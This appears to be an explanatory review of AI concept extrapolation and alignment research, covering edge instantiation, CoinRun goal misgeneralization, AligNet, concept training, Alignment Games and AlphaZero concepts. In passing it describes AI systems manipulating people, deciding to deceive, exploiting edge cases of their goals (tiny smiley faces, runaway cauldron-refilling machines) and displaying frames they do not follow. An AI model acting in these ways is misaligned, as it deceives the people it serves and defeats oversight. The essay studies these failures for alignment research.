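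A simple ban on pressuring people wouldn't work either. In the first part of *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026), Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, describes a system that tells a parent they must act immediately to save their child and that there is no time to explain. Parents would want to hear this if it were true, but they would not want the system to have let the danger develop to make them obey. Armstrong also argues that people don't yet have criteria for what will count as tricking them in some future situations. A system that followed their present concept could therefore do things they would later have recognized as tricks.

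Carlsmith doesn't think people have to answer every question like this before they can build advanced AI safely. A system doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognize that people don't want it to kill them, copy itself to outside computers or lie about its motives. Unclear cases are also often less important. There may be no answer to whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but the pattern also lacks much of what people value in living things. In many other cases, the system can ask people.

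Carlsmith suggests that developers first build systems that avoid flagrant misconduct, then use them to help with the harder questions. One problem with this plan is that the first systems would already be able to manipulate the people they were helping. The distinction between flagrant and subtle cases isn't completely reliable either. Carlsmith mentions that a system committed to honesty might reflect on that value, decide that something else outweighs it, and start to deceive people.

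### Boundary cases under optimization

Yudkowsky has a different reason to worry about unusual cases, which is that a powerful system will look for them. In *Edge instantiation*, an article last edited in 2016, he discusses a proposal by Bill Hibbard to give AI systems the goal of making people smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling people. Suppose a system counts anything that looks like a smiling face and tries to make as many as possible. If it has an amount of material M and each face uses an amount m, it can make

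number of faces = M / m

The number is largest when m is as small as possible, so the system would make the smallest object that its concept still accepts. That object would be at the edge of the concept and look nothing like what the original photographs show. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes Yudkowsky's warning that even a million labeled pictures might not determine how a system classifies a molecule-sized smiley face.

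Rare mistakes matter more when a system searches widely. Suppose a system misclassifies one possible action in a million. Someone who tested 1,000 actions at random would have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding a mistake, but a system that considered a billion actions would encounter about 1,000 mistakes. If it rated some of those misclassified actions above every correctly classified one, it would choose one of them.

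Yudkowsky argues that obvious patches don't work. Suppose a system told to fill a cauldron floods the building because more water earns a higher score. The programmer changes the score to 1 for at least four buckets, which is enough to fill the cauldron, and 0 otherwise. The system can still raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by building machines that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong. If the programmer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build a machine that moves the rest. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky makes a similar point about paperclips. A system told to ask us whether each object is a paperclip would run into boundary cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes".

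Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the optimization that a particular system actually applies to it. A system that checks whether each of its actions is honest, without trying to be as honest as possible, has less reason to search for strange cases. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he compares this with a cat classifier, which can be reliable enough to use without matching people on every picture or resisting every image designed to fool it. He accepts that pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal hard enough would make the world almost worthless to people, so he instead proposes building systems that follow instructions and reject certain kinds of action.

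This reply is less reassuring if the system also has an ambitious task. Suppose a dealer tells it to be honest and to sell as many cars as possible. The system isn't trying to maximize honesty, but the sales target gives it a reason to look for persuasive statements that only just count as honest. Carlsmith acknowledges this difficulty, which he and Yudkowsky both describe as a search for the nearest option that nobody has blocked.

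The disagreement is partly about how much to infer from present systems. Carlsmith points out that training on human text gives models concepts such as honesty early on, and that their good behavior has carried over fairly well to new situations. He thinks people who treat failures as evidence should treat these successes as evidence too. Yudkowsky would answer that a system's good behavior can depend on its limited abilities. A weak system with the goal of producing smiles might have no better option than to make people happy, so its behavior would look fine until it became able to manufacture tiny smiling faces.

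### Whether people could check the results

Carlsmith suggests several ways to get AI systems to extend concepts well, most of which rely on people to produce examples of good philosophical reasoning or judge the systems' reasoning. A commenter on the forum version of *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* objects that Carlsmith understates the difficulty, because human feedback is slow and expensive and there are no trustworthy answers to check it against. The commenter also doubts that human judgments would remain reliable if a superhuman system were optimizing for them. This doubt is similar to Yudkowsky's argument, because "an answer that people would approve of" is itself a concept with boundary cases, including bad answers that people find convincing.

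The same commenter finds the results so far underwhelming for scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. A system might also seem competent at philosophy while lacking important parts of how people do it. If AI systems surpassed people at most other work before anyone noticed this, it could be too late to stop.

Carlsmith agrees that philosophy may be unusually hard to evaluate, so the dispute is mainly about whether the methods he lists will be good enough in time. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* argues that AI systems could make progress quickly because philosophy doesn't require experiments on the physical world, and that developers could probably reproduce whatever allows people to gain philosophical knowledge. These are good reasons to expect AI systems to be capable of philosophy, but they have less bearing on disposition,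 which Carlsmith considers the main problem.

### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong and his collaborators have tried to turn extending a concept into a technical problem. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define the task as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. They want to solve model splintering, which happens when the world, or a system's picture of it, changes so that the old concept no longer clearly applies.

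AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast episode, uses mass as an example. In Newton's physics, an object's mass doesn't depend on its speed. After Einstein, physicists could keep the word for the object's mass at rest, m, or apply it to a quantity that increases with speed:

relativistic mass = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. For an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton could not have made any measurement that favored one over the other. At 87 percent of the speed of light, the second is about twice the first. Most physicists now use "mass" for the mass at rest because it is more convenient, though Newton's concept did not require that choice.

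In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues tested a method for extending a goal. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid monsters and lava to reach a coin. An earlier paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), had shown that if the coin is always at the right end during training, the AI player learns to go to the right end and often runs past the coin when the researchers move it. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same rewards in training, so the player had no evidence about which the designers meant.

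Armstrong and colleagues trained a player in this way on 100,000 levels, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. They compared it with a simple program that kept moving right and sometimes jumped, and with players that used the researchers' Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE).

ACE recorded the first 50 steps of play in each of 50 new levels, without receiving any rewards. It compared these recordings with the training levels and produced two candidates for the goal, one corresponding to reaching the right end of the level and the other to getting the coin. A "prudent" player then pursued the average of the two. For another player, ACE produced a typical high-scoring picture for each candidate so that a person could choose the correct one. That player then practiced on the new levels, scoring itself with the chosen candidate.

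| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, pursuing the goal a person chose | 71.70% |

A player with standard training did only 3.63 percentage points better than one that just moved right, a gain the researchers attribute to avoiding monsters and lava. The best ACE player beat that baseline by 16.2 points, and it would turn back for a coin it had passed. It still failed to get the coin in 28 percent of levels. The paper doesn't report how often a player trained with coins in random places would succeed, so it is hard to tell how many of these failures came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from playing badly. ACE is also proprietary, so others can't easily check how well it would work elsewhere.

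The best result depended on a person's single choice between two pictures, which settled which concept the designers had in mind. ACE found the ambiguity and presented it in a form that a person could resolve. That would be very useful for the two concepts of honesty, because a person who saw both could choose between them. It would help much less with manipulation if people couldn't understand the cases or if their choice depended on how the system presented them.

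More varied training also solves the CoinRun problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins at random within the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for a player to learn to find them anywhere. But the researchers knew to vary the coin's position. Someone who trained a system on honest and dishonest car sales might never think to vary how accurately the seller could predict the buyer's beliefs.

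Armstrong now pursues a broader program called value generalisation. He argues that most known failures of AI alignment happen because a system extends a goal or concept badly, and that no method will succeed without solving this problem. The first claim is plausible for cases like CoinRun, but grouping failures this broadly doesn't show that one method could fix them all. Since a system might be able to extend values well without doing so, he wants to build that ability into the system's goals. In August, *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) listed the program's inputs as investment or grants, a small research team and a modest amount of computing power.

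### Whose concept, and how close a match

For many words, the task determines whose concept a system should use. A recipe app should use the cook's concept of fruit, and a botany database should use the botanist's. Ethical concepts are harder because people who disagree about them often have to live with the same decision. Carlsmith treats "whose version of philosophy?" as a question like "aligned to whom?" and leaves it open, assuming only that the answer is some person or group.

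The commenter who thought Carlsmith too optimistic also objects to leaving this open. People disagree so much about philosophy, even within a single tradition, that many of them must be wrong. Developers would apparently have to impose one tradition on everyone, have AI systems reproduce the whole range of traditions, or find some compromise, and the commenter finds none of these acceptable. Reproducing the whole range would also leave some decisions open, since a system that understood every view about experiments on pigs would still have to choose whether to help with one. Another commenter questions the method of reflection, arguing that it could be a mistake to make reflective equilibrium part of the definition of human-like philosophy.

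A single person's values may not settle a new case either. A slide from Armstrong's talk *“Generalised” models* gives the example of a Croatian who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. These loyalties were compatible then, but they conflicted when Yugoslavia broke up. Even someone who knew all of this person's earlier choices might not have been able to predict which loyalty would win, and the person might not have known either.

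People's concepts differ, so a system can't match everyone's exactly, and this human ceiling limits how much agreement anyone can expect. Carlsmith argues that an exact match isn't necessary. Two people with slightly different concepts of honesty can both be honest enough in the cases that matter, and so could an AI system with a somewhat inhuman concept, which he calls "schmonesty". On this view, how much a difference matters depends on which cases it affects and what the system does in them. A system that occasionally kept quiet when people would have wanted an answer might be tolerable, but it would be much more dangerous if it considered anything true acceptable to say, even a statement cleverly selected to control the listener.

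An overall rate of agreement can't distinguish these systems, because both might agree with people 99 percent of the time. Carlsmith adds that the match usually has to be closer in difficult cases, where small differences between concepts are more likely to change the answer. Widespread use is another reason to demand a closer match. A doctor can notice when a colleague has a strange idea of what counts as pressuring a patient, but if millions of patients consult copies of one model, the same mistake may occur in every conversation, and a second opinion from another copy won't reveal it.

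Matching human concepts exactly might not be desirable, even if it were possible. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that humanity's moral record suggests aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They add that it isn't obvious what to align AI with instead. A system that had learned the concept of a person from 18th-century slaveholders might have matched their concept perfectly and helped them do terrible things.

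Carlsmith's standard is what people would endorse on reflection, which leaves room to correct mistakes in their present concepts, as when someone changes their mind about eating meat. But a system that had improved on those concepts could look much like one that had misunderstood them. People would have to examine its reasons to tell the difference, and a sufficiently persuasive system could make bad reasons sound convincing.

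## Bringing human and machine concepts into agreement

If a model groups lizards with plants, developers can retrain it, or users can correct it during use. If the model has a useful concept that people lack, people can try to learn it. Researchers have worked on all three approaches, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Teaching vision models what people find similar

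Given pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish as the odd one out. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that most vision models choose the cat, because they rely more on features such as background color and texture. The THINGS collection of human odd-one-out choices covers only 1,854 pictures, and a powerful model trained directly on so few soon overfits and loses many of its earlier skills.

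Google DeepMind's AligNet avoids this problem by using the human choices to train a stand-in for people. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, describe the method, which has three steps:

1. They froze a large vision model called SigLIP and trained a small adapter on top of it. The adapter turns a picture's vector x into a new vector, Wx + b. Training adjusted W and b until the new vectors predicted people's choices, while a penalty kept the adapter from changing too much of what the model already knew about which pictures were alike.
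2. They used this adapted model, the teacher, to sort about 1.3 million other pictures into 500 clusters. They then made 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how likely the teacher thought each pair was to be the most similar.
3. They trained other vision models, the students, to give the same probabilities as the teacher. Another penalty kept each student close to its original settings.

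The adapter raised the teacher's accuracy at predicting people's choices from 44.2 to 61.7 percent. That took it from about a third of the way between guessing and the human ceiling to about 85 percent of the way.

The students learn how sure to be as well as which picture to choose. For each triplet, training reduces

loss = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs. Suppose the teacher gives the fox and the cat an 80 percent chance of being the most similar pair, and gives each of the other pairs 10 percent. A student that gives 60 percent to the fox and the starfish, 30 percent to the fox and the cat, and 10 percent to the cat and the starfish has a loss of about 0.61. A student that is 98 percent sure of the fox and the cat, and splits the rest evenly, makes the right choice but still has a loss of about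 0.30, because it is more certain than the teacher.

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people to test the students. The table shows how often the models chose the same picture as the majority, and how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Pictures in the triplet | Models before | Models after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
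| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The models improved most on broad distinctions, where they had been weakest. Before training, one standard classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that had similar colors, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them closer to other animals. The student models' scores above the human figure show only that they predict the majority answer well, as with the tomato question.

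The student models also became unsure about the same triplets as people. When the three pictures in a triplet came from different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose to about 0.5, from between −0.01 and 0.18.

The improvement carried over to other ways of measuring similarity, such as asking people to place similar pictures close together on a screen. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that one correlation on such a task rose more than 14-fold. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, this one must have started below about 0.07, so the large multiple partly reflects how poor the original match was.

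The student models also got better at some practical tasks. When they had to learn each category from a single labeled picture, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and one model's accuracy at recognizing pets rose 2.7-fold. They also did better when the training and test pictures showed different kinds of the same thing, such as different breeds of dog. On a set of natural photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

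We can't easily tell how much of this practical improvement came from the human choices, because the teacher had learned from a huge collection of pictures and captions, and the students could have picked up some of that knowledge from its answers. The evidence that the human choices improved agreement with people is clearer. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared an AligNet model with a baseline that lacked the human alignment, and when the two disagreed, every participant agreed with the AligNet model more often.

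AligNet gives a model one fixed set of similarities, but people's judgments vary across contexts, individuals and cultures. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge this and add that human judgments contain mistakes that a useful system should not copy. The method also makes models more like one another because they all learn from the same teacher, so agreement between AligNet models is not evidence that separately trained networks converge on the same concepts.

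### Predicting a set of words instead of one

Muttenthaler and colleagues expect language models to have a similar weakness, because predicting the next word mostly teaches a model to choose between likely words and teaches it less about how they relate to unlikely ones. In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) tried changing what the model has to predict. If a text says a sticker can be "placed" anywhere, ordinary training counts "attached" as wrong, just like "eaten". Their method, concept training, rewards the model for predicting any word that would mean the same thing in that sentence.

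They applied it to nouns, verbs and adjectives that the model processes as single tokens, which made up about 24 percent of the tokens in the training texts. For each of these words, they took the model's 100 likeliest predictions and kept the ones that could replace the original. To choose them, they either compared the words' vectors or asked a version of the same model that follows instructions. The training loss for each word is

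loss = (1 − λ) × L_word + λ × L_concept

L_word is the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the original word. L_concept is −ln of the total probability of all the words in the set, and λ is the weight on L_concept. Suppose the model gives "placed" a probability of 0.20, "attached" 0.15, "put" 0.10 and "positioned" 0.05. The usual loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61, and the concept loss is −ln 0.50, or about 0.69.

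The concept loss would be the same however the model divided the 0.50 among the four words. Concept training therefore stops penalizing synonyms, but it doesn't require a model to treat them as equally good.

Zhang and colleagues trained nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on a few thousand short texts. They then compared the similarity of the models' sentence vectors with people's ratings of how similar the sentences were. The table gives the average correlation on nine tests for the models that gained least and most from concept training. These results are for training in which the researchers used vectors to choose the synonyms and took the texts from one of their two collections. The "after" columns show the results after they also trained each model directly to place sentences with related meanings close together.

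| Earlier training | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 1.7B, before | Qwen 1.7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.525 | 0.824 | 0.425 | 0.796 |
| Ordinary training on the same texts | 0.525 | 0.822 | 0.442 | 0.801 |
| Concept training | 0.529 | 0.824 | 0.485 | 0.798 |
| Concept training with random words as "synonyms" | 0.442 | 0.820 | 0.189 | 0.799 |

Before the direct training, concept training beat ordinary training for all nine models, but by only about 0.016 on average. Random synonyms did damage, which supports the claim that the gain depends on meaning. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving nouns, verbs and adjectives more weight in ordinary training, but this worked less well than concept training.

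The direct training erased almost all the differences, even for models that had learned from random synonyms. Zhang and colleagues reasonably point out that this training targets sentence similarity, which their method improves only as a by-product. But someone who saw only the final scores could not tell a model that had learned sensible synonyms from one that had learned random ones.

Concept training also had mixed effects on other abilities. The models did slightly better on questions that required scientific or factual knowledge but no better on tests of common sense. They became better at predicting nouns, verbs and adjectives but slightly worse at predicting text overall than models with ordinary extra training. Applying the concept loss to just one word per text worked about as well on the similarity tests as applying it to every eligible word. The training therefore probably made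 a general change in how the models arrange meanings, rather than teaching them many individual concepts from their synonym sets.

Apart from spot checks, the synonym sets use no human judgments. This makes the method less expensive, but training then relies on which words the model already treats as interchangeable, and could reinforce its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could stretch the boundaries of concepts too far or amplify stereotypes. They mention that "dog" and "pet" can evoke the same concept in some contexts, but a model that treated the words as interchangeable everywhere would mistakenly class pet cats as dogs.

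### Repairing a misunderstanding in conversation

Retraining can't settle in advance what a word will mean in every task. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks an AI system to make a science camp poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old." The system adds bright colors, rounded lettering and cartoons, but the person wanted less text and bold, simple shapes. Both interpretations are sensible, and the person and the system may have the same concepts of a poster and a five-year-old.

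Subramonyam and colleagues call the interpretation that someone builds for a particular task a situated conceptual frame. They write the frame of collaborator k as

F_k = (A_k, V_k, v_k, R_k, C_k, O_k, W_k, CF_k)

A is the set of attributes that the collaborator treats as relevant, such as color. V gives the possible values of each attribute, and v the preferred ones. R contains relations between attributes, C the constraints on what is allowed, O the goals to optimize, W the importance of each element, and CF the broader framing of the task. The divergence between two frames for a task T is a list of differences:

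Δ_T(F_i, F_j) = (Δ_A, Δ_V, Δ_R, Δ_C, Δ_O, Δ_W, Δ_CF)

The table shows how the frames for the poster might differ. Some of the entries are added here to complete the example.

| Part of the frame | The person | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Amount of text, shapes, simplicity | Color, lettering, imagery |
| Preferred values | Little text, bold shapes | Bright colors, rounded letters, cartoons |
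| Relations | Less text leaves room for larger letters | More cartoons make the poster more playful |
| Constraints | A child must understand it from across the room | Everything must fit on the page |
| Goals | Make it clear | Make it fun |
| Importance | Readability matters most | Novelty matters most |
| Broader framing | A display in a children's museum | A birthday invitation |

If the person replies "make it less childish", the system might remove the cartoons but leave all the text, or mute colors that the person liked. Subramonyam and colleagues propose that the system show the frame it is using so that the person can correct the interpretation directly. The person could point out that the list of attributes omits the amount of text, say that "playful" doesn't mean busy, and put readability ahead of novelty.

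They call such corrections alignment moves and an exchange of them an alignment game. Their 34 moves include some that change the information the system works from ("This will be viewed from across a school hallway"), some that change how it reasons ("Imagine a five-year-old seeing this from across the hallway") and some that edit the frame itself ("Prioritize readability over novelty"). The exchange can stop when the remaining differences between the two frames no longer matter for the task. This resembles the standard Rane and colleagues set with their apple example.

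The formula for divergence lists the places where two frames can differ, but it does not measure the divergence. It has no units, no rule for combining the seven differences into a total, and no threshold below which they stop mattering. Someone has to judge whether a disagreement about color matters more than one about text.

The evidence for the framework is also limited. Subramonyam and colleagues developed it from existing theories of cognition and more than 200 hours of discussion, and they illustrate it with problems that users had reported with three earlier systems. One of these systems generated quiz questions from textbooks, and an evaluation found that it had trouble identifying what to focus on. They suggest that it may have judged importance by surface features, such as how often a name appeared, whereas a teacher would have wanted questions about causes. They describe how a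 teacher could correct this by removing some attributes and giving others more weight, but they did not build the improved system or test it with teachers. They also acknowledge that a difference in concepts may not have caused the original problem.

A displayed frame might also not match what guides the system. Subramonyam and colleagues treat it as a tool for interaction, not a readout of the model's internal states. Like the models in the potemkin tests, a system might accept the correction, display a perfect new frame and still produce a crowded poster. A researcher could check for this by changing one part of the frame, such as the amount of text, and seeing whether the poster changes to match and otherwise stays the same.

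The person also has to notice that something is wrong. This is easy with a poster, but someone who asks for a summary of a long report can't tell that the system left out something important unless they know the report themselves. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that future systems could start the exchange when they detect conflicting evidence about what the user means. This would help only when the system detected its own uncertainty.

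### Teaching people a machine's concepts

So far, the aim has been to bring a machine's concepts or interpretations closer to people's. In the recorded talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim (2023), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that people will also have to learn concepts from machines. Kim starts with the Korean concept of *jeong*, a feeling somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. Someone from another culture needs to learn a good deal about Korea to understand it fully. Kim expects a larger gap between people and machines, because they don't share basic things such as having families and wanting to survive.

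Kim writes H for what people can represent and M for what a machine can represent, so M − H is what only the machine can represent. Kim thinks AlphaGo's famous move came from M − H, and that unexpected and possibly harmful behavior is likely to come from it too. People who can describe a machine only in terms of H will miss that behavior. They may also fail to recognize that a machine has a concept of something they value, if it represents that concept in a form they can't read.

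To support this argument, Kim points to methods that explain an image classifier's answer by marking the pixels that mattered most. In 2018, Kim and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which made its predictions meaningless, but the explanations still looked almost the same. Kim blames this failure on the habit of forcing machines' reasoning into human terms and on the lack of a clear goal for such methods. The experiment is strong evidence against trusting those explanations, but weaker evidence that machines have concepts people lack, because a method could fail just as badly on a network whose concepts were entirely human.

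*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests the idea more directly, using the self-taught chess program AlphaZero. Earlier research had found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, which fits the natural abstraction hypothesis. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and that one player can teach to another. To find candidates, they chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, AlphaZero compares many possible sequences of moves. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector v, with as few nonzero numbers as possible, such that

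v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is AlphaZero's internal vector for a position in the sequence it chose and z⁻ is its vector for the matching position in a sequence it rejected. Such a vector may represent the reason for the choice.

Many of these vectors applied to only one position or represented ideas that people already knew, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. One filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether that version chose the stronger program's moves in other positions. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

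To check that a concept was new, the researchers tried to rebuild its vector from two sets of building blocks, one taken from AlphaZero's games and the other from top-level human games. They kept the concept if AlphaZero's set always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty test shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but it doesn't quite show that no person has the concept.

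The lessons for the grandmasters had three phases. The players first chose moves in a set of positions, then saw what AlphaZero would have played there, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Schut and colleagues gave no explanation in words, so the players had to work out what the examples had in common. All four players agreed with AlphaZero more often in the last phase than in the first. Kim adds that some players improved significantly, but that there were concepts none of them learned.

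In one of Kim's examples, AlphaZero gives up its queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight, together worth six. Human players seldom do this without an immediate gain such as checkmate. AlphaZero did it to gain long-term control of the board and provoke weaknesses in Black's position. The grandmasters could understand the plan once they saw it, and their comments on the concepts included "clever" and "unnatural".

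Getting experts of this level to change how they play is impressive, since Kim says their coaches may spend weeks, months or even years teaching them one new thing. But the players may not have learned AlphaZero's concept. After seeing a series of surprising moves, they may have started looking for surprising moves, which alone could raise their agreement with AlphaZero. They may also have learned a different concept that happens to recommend the same moves, as the models did when they solved grid puzzles with unintended rules. Testing the players on positions where AlphaZero's concept and the most likely alternatives recommend different moves would help to distinguish these explanations.

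Schut and colleagues also found that the new concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways. They suggest that people learn fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero lacks these expectations. If so, the grandmasters already knew most of the ideas and needed to learn when to use them. That gap is smaller than the one between someone who knows about *jeong* and someone who has never heard of it.

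Chess is unusually well suited to teaching people a machine's concepts, because the machine is clearly stronger than any person and researchers can check a student's moves against it. Someone trying to learn a machine's concept of honesty would have no similar way to tell a valuable new idea from a mistake.

The grandmasters could also learn from examples alone, without new vocabulary, though Schut and colleagues accept that communicating a machine's concepts may require new language. A new word would let people discuss a concept and correct one another's use of it, as Korean speakers can with *jeong*. But having the word doesn't guarantee having the concept. Someone can talk about beeches without being able to recognize one, and an engineer could use a name for one of AlphaZero's concepts without being able to pick the right move.

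### Do better scores carry over?

These methods change different things, so success with one doesn't replace the others.

| Method | What it changes | How long the change lasts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AligNet | Which pictures a model treats as similar | Until someone retrains the model | Tests of many vision models, with new human judgments |
| Concept training | Which words a model treats as interchangeable | Until someone retrains the model | Small gains in nine language models |
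| Alignment Games | How a system interprets a request | Usually one task | Examples, with no test of the method |
| Teaching machine concepts | What people know and can recognize | As long as people remember | Four grandmasters |

AligNet would not have helped with the poster because it cannot take a particular request into account, and a conversation about the poster would not stop the same system from grouping lizards with plants the next day.

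It is harder to know whether improving one part of conceptual agreement improves the others. Because models' concepts vary more between tasks than people's do, a model that has learned to judge similarity as people do may still draw a category's boundary where people wouldn't, or fail to use the category when solving a problem.

AligNet provides the best evidence of improvement beyond the original task. Its student models learned new categories from fewer pictures and recognized unfamiliar kinds of familiar things, and both tasks require extending a concept to new cases. But the tests used ordinary visible categories with known answers, so they don't show whether a model would extend a concept such as manipulation as people would, since pictures can't settle what counts as manipulation.

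The results for concept training are less encouraging, because it slightly increased similarity but did not improve common sense. The models that learned random synonyms also showed that a similarity score can reveal little.

Once developers train a model to match people on a test of similarity judgments, a high score on that test is weaker evidence about the rest of its concepts. Researchers could learn more by giving the model other tests before and after training. For example, they could ask a language model whether an olive is a vehicle, have it write and classify examples of a concept it has defined, and give it puzzles that expose unintended rules. If only the similarity score improved, the training would have taught the model to compare things as people do without making it much better at using human concepts.
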